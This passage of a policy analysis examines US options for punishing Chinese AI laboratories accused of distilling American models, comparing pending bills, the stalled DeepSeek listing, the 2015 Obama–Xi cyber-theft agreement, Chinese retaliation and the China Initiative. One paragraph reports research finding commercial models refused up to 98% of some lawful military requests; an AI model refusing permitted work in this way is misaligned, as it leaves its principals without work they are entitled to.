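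Neither bill sets a minimum scale for an attack, although the BLADE Act has "large-scale" in its full name. Under the House bill, officials could decide that the Toronto team was not worth punishing. Under the Senate bill, once Commerce had identified the team, the president would have to freeze any U.S. property the team had or send Congress a waiver. Commerce would probably never pursue such a case, but researchers would have to rely on its restraint.

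Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. Congress would lose little by adopting this definition, because it would still cover the conduct that Anthropic and the three agencies allege. It would also remove most of the risk to the Toronto team.

She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each party on the attackers list. Under both bills, Commerce could not publish a developer's confidential information without permission. A company could therefore be listed because of records that a competitor supplied and that it had never seen. Even a short summary would make mistakes, such as the implausible dates in the agencies' September advisory, easier to spot.

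Maldonado's last concern is the American government's own use of AI. The Defense Department wants models without restrictions on lawful military use, but recent research found that commercial models refused up to 98% of some kinds of military request. Maldonado thinks this creates pressure to use training to get around the refusals. She accepts that distilling a model the government has lawfully licensed is different from distilling one through false accounts, but wants officials to explain how their practices would meet the standard they set for others.

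### The listing that DeepSeek avoided

A company can avoid a penalty that officials have already approved. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that a committee of several government departments had agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. The committee had also approved listing the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had held off on listing them to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to two people familiar with the matter.

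Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, links the delay to President Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi Jinping. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). As of June, the government had not added anyone to the list since the previous October. Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

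The case against DeepSeek concerned its alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations, not distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the allegation to a senior State Department official, and the government has not proved it in court. The delay in blacklisting DeepSeek was therefore not a decision to forgive distillation, but it does show that officials may withhold a penalty for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct.

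DeepSeek's listing stalled after the committee had voted for it. The same could happen under H.R. 8283, which would require a committee vote on listing distillers but sets a deadline only for the vote, not for publishing the result. The BLADE Act would instead require Commerce to make the listing.

China's foreign ministry responded to the news by urging Washington to stop using trade and technology as weapons. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted a Chinese expert who said the delay, if the report was true, was "a positive signal" for US-China relations. DeepSeek is not known to have offered anything in return.

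### No listing for distillation

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the United States had put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, or frozen its property, for distillation. Z.AI, one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory, had been on the list since January 2025, but Commerce had put it there for helping to modernise China's military.

Commerce added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List in November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of the largest distillation campaign. The listing may hurt Alibaba, but it was imposed over chip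 diversion, not distillation. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November could hurt the laboratories more. Its licence requirement is intended to limit Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

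But the rule gives Moonshot little reason to stop distilling, because it restricts Chinese companies whether or not they distil. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, punishment deters an attack only to the extent that it exceeds what the attacker would face anyway. The rule could even make distillation more attractive, since a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to use another company's model as a short cut.

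### Bargaining power and credibility

Just Security defends the House bill's optional sanctions, arguing that discretion gives the president bargaining power that automatic sanctions would remove. He could postpone a penalty, make it depend on a company's conduct or use it in talks with Beijing. For example, he could withhold sanctions if a laboratory closed its fraudulent accounts and made commitments that the United States could verify.

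The opposing argument is that companies will not bargain over a threat they do not believe. The White House promised in April to explore ways to hold distillers accountable, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but by December no laboratory had visibly suffered either penalty for distillation. Just Security itself calls the long record of weak American responses to Chinese theft "a fair warning." Four months is not long for a sanctions decision, and officials may have made private threats. But the companies could see that Washington had spared DeepSeek over a more serious accusation.

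Both arguments depend on how much a company's expected penalty would change if it stopped distilling. In the invented cases below, sanctions would cost a laboratory $1bn. The last column shows that loss multiplied by the extra chance of sanctions if the laboratory continues.

| Invented case | Chance of sanctions if it carries on | Chance of sanctions if it stops | Extra expected cost of carrying on |
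|---|---|---|---|
| Optional sanctions that are rarely used | 2% | 1% | $10m |
| Mandatory sanctions for past and new attacks | 90% | 85% | $50m |
| Optional sanctions that are often used | 60% | 10% | $500m |
| Mandatory sanctions for new attacks only | 90% | 10% | $800m |

If the government rarely imposes sanctions, the laboratory has almost no reason to stop. Mandatory sanctions for past attacks give it little more reason, because it expects punishment whatever it does next. This supports Just Security's point about bargaining, although harsh penalties for past attacks could still discourage other companies from starting such attacks.

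The BLADE Act falls between these cases because of its waiver. Laboratories would have a reason to stop if the president regularly waived sanctions for those that did, and he would keep most of the bargaining power that Just Security values. He would have to defend each waiver to Congress, whereas under H.R. 8283 he could let a threat lapse without telling anyone. But he might also sign waivers for trade reasons, as happened informally with DeepSeek, and companies would then learn to take the mandatory law less seriously too.

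H.R. 8283 requires a vote only for attacks after the first assessment, which gives distillers a deadline for stopping and is worth keeping. Combining that deadline with the BLADE Act's mandatory penalties and public waivers would give laboratories a stronger incentive to stop than either bill does alone. It would also exempt the campaigns that led Congress to act, which members may find hard to accept.

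### Beijing's warning

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July to reports that American officials were considering sanctions over distillation. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry called the American approach "AI hegemony", and its other arguments were much the same as those it made in September, after the agencies' advisory.

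The ministry did not specify the measures. On the same day, it demanded that the United States withdraw a new 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods, so sanctions over distillation would have added to an existing trade dispute. American officials deciding whether to list a laboratory such as Moonshot had to consider retaliation against American companies uninvolved in the distillation dispute. Taking that risk seriously would have made them less likely to carry out Bessent's threat.

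## Diplomatic pressure and the 2015 agreement with China

In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised that his government would not hack American companies to help Chinese ones compete. Over the previous two and a half years, the US government and American security companies had named Chinese hackers, and the government had charged some of them and threatened sanctions. This episode is the closest thing to a test of whether combined pressure changes a state's conduct, because one of the security companies counted Chinese intrusions before and after the promise.

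### The threat of sanctions

On 1 April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks and cyber theft. The order also covered anyone outside the United States who received or used trade secrets for commercial gain, knowing they were stolen by hacking (Federal Register, 2015). This made the order a greater threat to Chinese companies than a criminal charge against a hacker.

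At the end of August, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order for the first time. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies, which could lose access to American financial markets and trade. Xi was due in Washington for his first state visit less than four weeks later.

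The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the administration for debating sanctions in public without imposing them. In the short run, however, Beijing took the threat seriously. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, his head of domestic security, to Washington for talks that included an all-night session on 11 September. Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, reports that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" on several issues and that American officials then put the sanctions on hold to avoid spoiling Xi's visit.

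They did not withdraw the threat. On 16 September, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

### The arrests and the promise

A week or two before the visit, China quietly arrested a handful of hackers whom American officials had accused of stealing commercial secrets for Chinese state-run companies (Benton's *In a first, Chinese hackers are arrested*). The Americans had supplied a list of names. A source quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Chinese government complies with US request, arrests hackers* said the Americans told China to "round them up" to prove it was serious.

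How much China gave up by arresting the hackers depends on who they were. Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* notes that it was unclear whether they belonged to the army. If they did, Beijing was punishing people who may have been following orders, but if they were freelancers, it could replace them. Krebs on Security (2015) points out that China had arrested hackers under American pressure before, so the arrests did not by themselves show a new policy.

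Obama and Xi announced their agreement on 25 September. Its central commitment, as given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), is that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. China thereby accepted, at least on paper, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit.

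The two governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests to investigate malicious activity coming from their territory, and to report the results. Ministers would review the responses twice a year, and there would be a hotline for disputes. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, so enforcement depended on American investigators noticing a breach and the US government renewing its threat.

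### FireEye's count of intrusions

In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn*, the most detailed measurement of what happened next. The report uses data from FireEye's investigations, the customer networks it monitored and its security products. It covers February 2013 to May 2016 and defines a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. FireEye found 262 compromises by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

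The number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 agreement. During that decline, FireEye also saw a dip just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

Journalists drew different conclusions from these figures. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports the view of security executives and government advisers that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) concludes from the same data that the agreement had only a small impact. Both could be right, because China may have mostly stopped the espionage before it promised to.

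FireEye's graph shows how many compromises were active each month, not how many began. FireEye counted 262 compromises over 40 months, an average of fewer than seven new ones a month. For more than 70 to be active at once, many must have lasted for months. The line would therefore fall if victims found intruders sooner, even if hackers broke in just as often. At seven new break-ins a month, cutting the average stay from ten months to two would reduce the number of active compromises from 70 to 14.

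Mandiant's release of more than 3,000 technical indicators in 2013 may have helped victims find intruders sooner, but faster detection is unlikely to explain the whole decline. At seven new break-ins a month, the average break-in would have to last less than three weeks for the number of active break-ins to drop below five.

The figures for the last few months are the least reliable. Victims often discover intrusions long after they begin, so FireEye probably did not yet know about some compromises that were active in the spring of 2016. It also saw mainly its own customers' networks, and acknowledged that its view varied by region.

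Some hacking continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected an American technology company's files about navigation software, probably to steal them.

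FireEye could not say whether intrusions targeting navigation technology broke the 2015 agreement. Both armies and businesses use such technology, and an investigator who can see that files were stolen rarely sees who uses them. Theft of model weights would present the same problem.

### Why the intrusions fell

The order of events rules out some explanations for the start of the decline.

| Date | Event |
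|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a campaign against corrupt officials of every rank |
| February 2013 | Mandiant accuses the army's Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | FireEye's data show more than 70 active compromises |
| May 2014 | American prosecutors charge five of the unit's officers |
| June 2014 | Canadian police arrest Su Bin |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
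| September 2015 | China arrests hackers and Xi makes his promise |
| December 2015 | The army puts its hackers under a new Strategic Support Force |
| May 2016 | FireEye's data show fewer than five active compromises |

The decline began before the promise and the sanctions order, so neither can have started it. Earlier American pressure is a more plausible cause, because the charges and Su's arrest came just as the decline began. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took such measures much more seriously than American sceptics did. Still, the timing is weak evidence, because China was changing in other ways at the same time.

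Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its scattered hacking units under central control. American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change in hacking was part of this effort, according to Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*. If fewer units chose their own targets, there could be fewer intrusions, with a larger share aimed at valuable military secrets. But the new force did not exist until the end of 2015, when most of the decline had probably already happened, so the reorganisation can explain the early decline only if units cut back in anticipation.

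The anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better. FireEye describes it as a crackdown on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes. Those could include army hackers who stole secrets for companies that paid them privately, and such hackers had reason to fear Xi's investigators whatever Washington did. If this explanation is right, Xi gave up little by making the promise, because he already wanted to stop what it forbade.

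Hacking may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. FireEye could have missed part of that move if the ministry used groups that FireEye did not yet recognise as Chinese. However, most of the signs of the move that researchers reported date from late 2017 and early 2018, so the move may explain the later return of hacking better than the earlier decline.

Better concealment may also explain some of the decline, and FireEye found some evidence of it. After researchers exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group built replacements, some of which could evade detection. But another group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, which counts against a general order either to hide better or to stop.

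Some hackers changed targets. One group that had broken into several American organisations moved on to Taiwan, India and Japan. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky saw a burst of spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015, according to Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). Russia is not among the 25 countries in FireEye's count, so hackers who moved there would have dropped out of the data, though American companies would still have benefited from the move.

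FireEye credits Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. That is plausible, but a single graph cannot show how much each contributed. The arrests are better evidence that pressure had some effect, because China worked from an American list and made them while sanctions were pending. If officials did arrange the dip before the visit, that also suggests Beijing could restrain at least some hackers when it had an immediate reason to.

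### The return of commercial hacking

Commercial theft did not stop completely even in the first months. American prosecutors alleged that one of Boyusec's hackers stole files about a satellite-navigation product from the American company Trimble in January 2016, four months after the promise. Researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the ministry of ordering the theft.

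In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published an investigation into how China acquires foreign technology. It found, among other things, that the Chinese government had conducted and supported hacking of American companies to obtain trade secrets and other confidential business information. In an update that November, the office concluded that China had not fundamentally changed its practices. The office had reason to emphasise such evidence, since the investigation provided the legal basis for American tariffs.

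In December 2018, prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom they accused of belonging to a hacking group that security researchers call APT10. The two men allegedly worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the city's bureau of the Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, the group had stolen from more than 45 technology companies since about 2006. From about 2014, it allegedly also broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used their access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. Neither man has stood trial, so the ministry's involvement remains an allegation.

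American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. If the prosecutors' dates are right, APT10 was active throughout the years when FireEye's numbers were falling, so it would be misleading to say that China stopped stealing and later resumed. APT10's method may also have kept some thefts out of such counts, because a hacker who takes over a service provider can enter its clients' networks with valid passwords, which looks much like ordinary maintenance.

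One possible reason hacking returned is that the threat behind the promise faded. Before his visit, Xi had a deadline and an embarrassment to avoid, but neither remained once the visit was over. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints that included hacking, so stopping the hacking alone would not have spared China the tariffs. The tariffs can explain at most part of the return, because the theft from Trimble happened more than two years before them.

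### Diplomatic warnings in 2026

In a cable of 24 April 2026, the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese distillation. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* quotes the department as saying the warnings would "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". The department sent a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic message, for American diplomats to raise with China, according to The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026).

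Other governments can make distillation less profitable by refusing to buy the resulting models. Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned officials from using DeepSeek over data privacy, so they were receptive to the warning. Governments can also act against the resellers that hide distillers' identities. Many of the proxy networks operate outside China, which Just Security gives as a reason to involve allies. Neither step would stop private developers from downloading models whose weights are already public.

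The message to Beijing is harder to judge because neither government published it. It may have asked China to restrain particular companies or only registered a complaint. Just Security argued that Washington should tell Beijing directly what consequences continued distillation would bring. China's embassy had already called similar White House accusations "baseless" and said that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property*.

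### Three summits

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each meeting gave the Americans a chance to seek a promise like the one from 2015.

Three major American developers had reported distillation by the time of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing, but the two sides gave competition over AI and hacking only "a light touch", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. They paid more attention to safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

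DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes Chinese fears that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its networks exposed. These fears gave Beijing a reason to hold talks on misuse and crisis communication, but not to restrict distillation, which helps Chinese companies catch up.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September, 15 days before Xi arrived in Washington. The timing resembled the 2015 sanctions threat, but the outcome differed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a communication channel for AI incidents and a $30bn reciprocal tariff reduction, but mentions neither theft nor distillation. The White House described the AI measures in almost the same words,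 except that it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Xinhua's list does not define an AI incident. The theft of a frontier model's weights might be serious enough to discuss through the new channel, but routine distillation probably would not be. The list also reports that joint work against drug trafficking had led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. Chinese and American police could evidently still cooperate on arrests, as they had in 2015, but neither government announced any arrests over AI.

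*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi proposed more cooperation on AI just before the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting on 19 November that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump may have raised distillation with Xi privately at any of the three summits, but by early December there was no public sign that China had made any commitment about it.

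### Why 2015 produced a promise and 2026 did not

The two campaigns differed in what Washington threatened and what it asked for.

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main suspects | The army and other hackers thought to work for the state | Companies, "likely" with the government's awareness |
| Threat | Sanctions on about five companies, under an order already signed | Sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table" |
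| Public demand of Beijing | Stop government hacking for commercial gain | None as specific |
| Chinese response before the visit | Arrests from an American list | Denials and a threat of countermeasures |
| Outcome | A promise not to conduct or support commercial cyber theft | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |

In 2015 Xi could meet the demand by giving orders to his own army, and he may have wanted more control over it anyway. A promise to stop distillation would be harder to get because Beijing calls it an ordinary commercial technique. Agreeing to stop would look like admitting that China's best-known AI companies had cheated.

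In 2015, the United States held back a penalty before a summit with China and got arrests and a promise in return. It later held back a listing of DeepSeek for alleged support for the military, also before a summit, but China is not known to have offered anything in return.

Even if China still considers itself bound by its 2015 promise, the promise covers only some of the ways a state might obtain AI technology.

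- If the Ministry of State Security hacked an American developer and gave the model weights to a Chinese company to sell, it would break the promise.
- If the army copied the same weights to plan operations, it would not.
- If an intelligence officer paid an engineer to carry out printed chip designs, the promise would not apply, because it covers only cyber-enabled theft.
- If a company covertly distilled an American model, the promise would apply only if distillation counts as theft and the government knowingly supported it. The three agencies alleged awareness, which is less than support.

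A promise about distillation would therefore have to name the practice and specify what Beijing must do about private companies. The 2015 agreement's procedure for investigating malicious activity at the other side's request could be a starting point. Washington could hand over lists of fraudulent accounts, and Beijing could find and stop whoever was paying for them.

American developers could partly check whether China was complying, because every distillation request passes through their systems. But they could mistake better-hidden distillation for compliance, as FireEye might have done with hacking. Beijing would probably also ask for the same protection for Chinese models, which it says American companies distil on a large scale.

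## What punishment costs the country that imposes it

A government may know who carried out a theft and still do nothing, because punishing the thief also harms its own country. This harm lowers the chance that the government responds to a theft it has attributed, which is r in the formula for a thief's decision. The harm often falls on people who have nothing to do with the theft. Sanctions on a Chinese competitor may benefit an AI developer but harm a mining company or a university.

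### China's own lists

Since 2020 China has built lists that work much like the American ones. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts the parties that China added each year.

| List | What it can do | Parties added |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-foreign sanctions | Freeze assets in China, bar dealings and refuse entry | 2 in 2022, 7 in 2023, 113 in 2024, 39 in 2025 |
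| Unreliable entities | Bar trade with China and investment there | 2 in 2023, 3 in 2024, 76 in 2025 |
| Export control | Cut off Chinese goods that have both civilian and military uses | 82 in 2025 |

China added almost the same number of entries to the first two lists combined in 2024 and in 2025, but in 2025 it also began using the third heavily. WilmerHale considers the sanctions largely symbolic, because most of the targets are defence companies that sell to Taiwan and do little business with China.

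On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military, which drew AI companies into a dispute over such lists. The list's main legal effect, which began on 30 June, is to stop the Pentagon from buying directly from the listed companies. It does not freeze property or block exports.

China responded on 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon's announcement. The finance ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, and the commerce ministry put ten on the export control list. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* (2026) says Beijing did not formally call this retaliation, but the commerce ministry effectively did so by blaming the "wrongful expansion" of the Pentagon's list, as quoted in Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026).

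The 46 companies lost little, since most were defence contractors already under Chinese restrictions. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington supports to reduce its dependence on China for rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Squire Patton Boggs treats the measure against the ten as the more serious one, but Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* argues that the two companies had little chance of getting the Chinese materials they needed anyway.

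Even so, the response was stronger than some experts expected. Geopolitechs had put the chance of any retaliation at about 30%, partly because Beijing had only complained when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL a year earlier. A list with so little legal force led to countermeasures, so American officials have to expect worse if they freeze the property of a company as important as Alibaba.

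China can also do much more than it did in June. In October 2025 it announced new export controls on rare earths, which affect far more companies than a list of named companies does. Ji and Ma, in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*, report that on the same day China added 14 organisations to its unreliable entity list. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made. China forbade its own companies and citizens to share data with TechInsights. The ban could make it harder to prove that a Chinese chip copies a stolen design, so retaliation may make both attribution and a response less likely.

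### Scientists who leave or never come

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to find and prosecute espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Under the initiative, it also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of cases at 77, using a tally by MIT Technology Review. The magazine found in December 2021 that prosecutors had won convictions against only about a quarter of those charged. Many of the others had not been acquitted but were in China or awaiting trial.

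The cases against academics did the most damage to the China Initiative's reputation. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen a few months later. Both cases concerned allegedly undisclosed ties to China, and neither man was charged with stealing anything.

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* summarises a study of how scientists of Chinese descent reacted. In a survey of 1,304 of them in the winter of 2021–22, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the United States. Of those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

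The researchers also used the addresses on scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in America and moved abroad. The number leaving each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the study reports a 75% increase after the Initiative began. Some of the rise may reflect a larger number of Chinese scientists in America, since these are counts rather than rates. China was also offering better jobs and more research money.

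Flynn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political tension from that of China's growing appeal by comparing Chinese students and scientists with similar groups from elsewhere. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the country became 8% to 11% less productive. But many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the Initiative, and affected people whom prosecutors were unlikely to investigate. Flynn and colleagues therefore blame a wider sense of hostility, which the Initiative probably made worse but cannot have started.

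Leading AI researchers were less likely to leave than these figures might suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions and published at a leading AI conference in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company that Washington now accuses of distilling Fable. Nothing suggests that prosecutions drove him away, but his case shows how much one departure can matter. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about students who stay in China than about researchers who leave the United States.

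Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the Initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he thought that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He warned that the resulting mistrust could alienate the communities that Beijing targets. That could make thieves harder to catch, since an engineer who fears the FBI is less likely to report an approach from a Chinese recruiter.

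Defenders of the Initiative say that Olsen gave in to a false accusation. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Olsen that 80% of the department's economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Grassley also claimed Olsen had conceded that every criticism was unfounded, which goes well beyond what Olsen said. *Why reintroducing the China Initiative is critical for American innovation*, a Washington Examiner article by the sponsor of a bill to revive the programme, argues that the Initiative protected American technology and made universities more alert to Chinese influence.

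In defence of the Initiative, Grassley notes that the FBI was opening a new China case every 12 hours, and the bill's sponsor puts the bureau's active investigations at more than 2,000. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, points out that the total stayed at about 2,000 both during and after the Initiative, so by this measure the programme did not reduce the threat. The defenders' claim that China accounts for most of these crimes is stronger, but prosecutors can act on it without charging professors over paperwork.

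Olsen required closer supervision of academic cases and told prosecutors to weigh the evidence of intent and the link to national security. This made charges less likely in weak cases, but the Justice Department still charged Linwei Ding two years later. Reviving the China Initiative remains politically difficult. In September 2025 a House committee approved language directing the department to restore the Initiative's policies, but lawmakers removed that language after civil rights groups objected, according to Advancing Justice | AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

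### Companies at home

Sanctions and export controls work only if companies check whom they are dealing with. In AI, much of this checking falls to cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule on overseas data centres that took effect in November 2026 creates a similar problem for anyone renting out advanced American chips, because a customer in Singapore may belong to a Chinese company or be renting for one.

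The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, shows what these checks can involve. In May 2025 American officials asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia can afford to trace its customers and turn some away, but a small cloud company may struggle to do either.

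Penalties on Chinese laboratories would also hurt American firms that build products on those laboratories' models. Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups do so, and names Airbnb's customer-service chatbot and Cursor among the larger users. The estimate seems too high for startups as a whole, and the senator was using it to warn against dependence on China. Still, without these cheap models, many firms would have to pay more or rebuild their products.

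When officials threatened sanctions in July 2026, nearly 200 startups asked the administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Palantir signed a separate letter defending open-weight models in general. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft shared that letter. Anthropic did not sign it. The company opposed a blanket ban on open models but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, according to Just Security. Companies on each side were defending their commercial interests as well as their principles.

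How much these firms would lose depends on the penalty. Axios reports that putting a laboratory on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Strictly, the list covers only exports, so a startup could probably keep running weights it had already downloaded. But cloud providers might stop hosting the model as a precaution, and the startup could have trouble working with the laboratory on improvements. Blocking sanctions would also stop the startup from paying the laboratory for access.

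In its July statement on the sanctions threat, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry cited the nearly 200 startups as evidence that American industry opposed sanctions. Chinese laboratories could conclude the same and take the threat less seriously. The administration had already withheld the DeepSeek listing for diplomatic reasons, and TechRadar expected that going ahead with it would also provoke a backlash from American companies.

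### Victims who keep quiet

Governments often depend on victims to tell them about a theft. Google called the FBI within days of learning the extent of Ding's copying, but other companies have not reported thefts. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board but neither the public nor the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but the FBI had no chance to check whether they were right.

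A publicly traded company may also fear for its share price. Since late 2023, American rules have required such companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company makes that judgement itself. When prosecutors charged the five Chinese army officers in 2014, Alcoa had not told investors it was a victim, and said that to its knowledge the hackers had taken nothing material. A developer whose weights are copied still has a working model and the same customers the next day, so it could plausibly make the same claim.

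A trial also risks exposing the secrets, because the defence needs to examine what the defendant allegedly stole. Ding's expert witness, for example, assessed the 105 documents at the centre of his case. Judges can seal evidence and restrict who sees it, but every additional lawyer or expert with access could leak it. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that men accused of trying to buy the secrets of the cancer drug Taxol had no automatic right to see them, because an attempt can be a crime even if the secrets turn out not to be real.

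Companies that sell to China have another reason to stay silent about theft, since they could lose those sales. After Micron sued UMC and Fujian Jinhua over its memory-chip designs, the two companies sued Micron in China for patent infringement. In July 2018 a Chinese court temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products there. Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China, had no sales there to lose when it named Chinese laboratories. A chip designer with large Chinese customers might stay silent, so the public record probably understates thefts from such companies.

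When victims don't report some thefts, the overall chance of punishment falls before officials have decided anything. In the earlier hypothetical example, the thief faced an 8% chance of punishment, and it took a $6bn loss to deter him. If victims report only half of the thefts they discover, the chance falls to 4% and the loss needed to deter him doubles to $12bn.

### Narrower penalties

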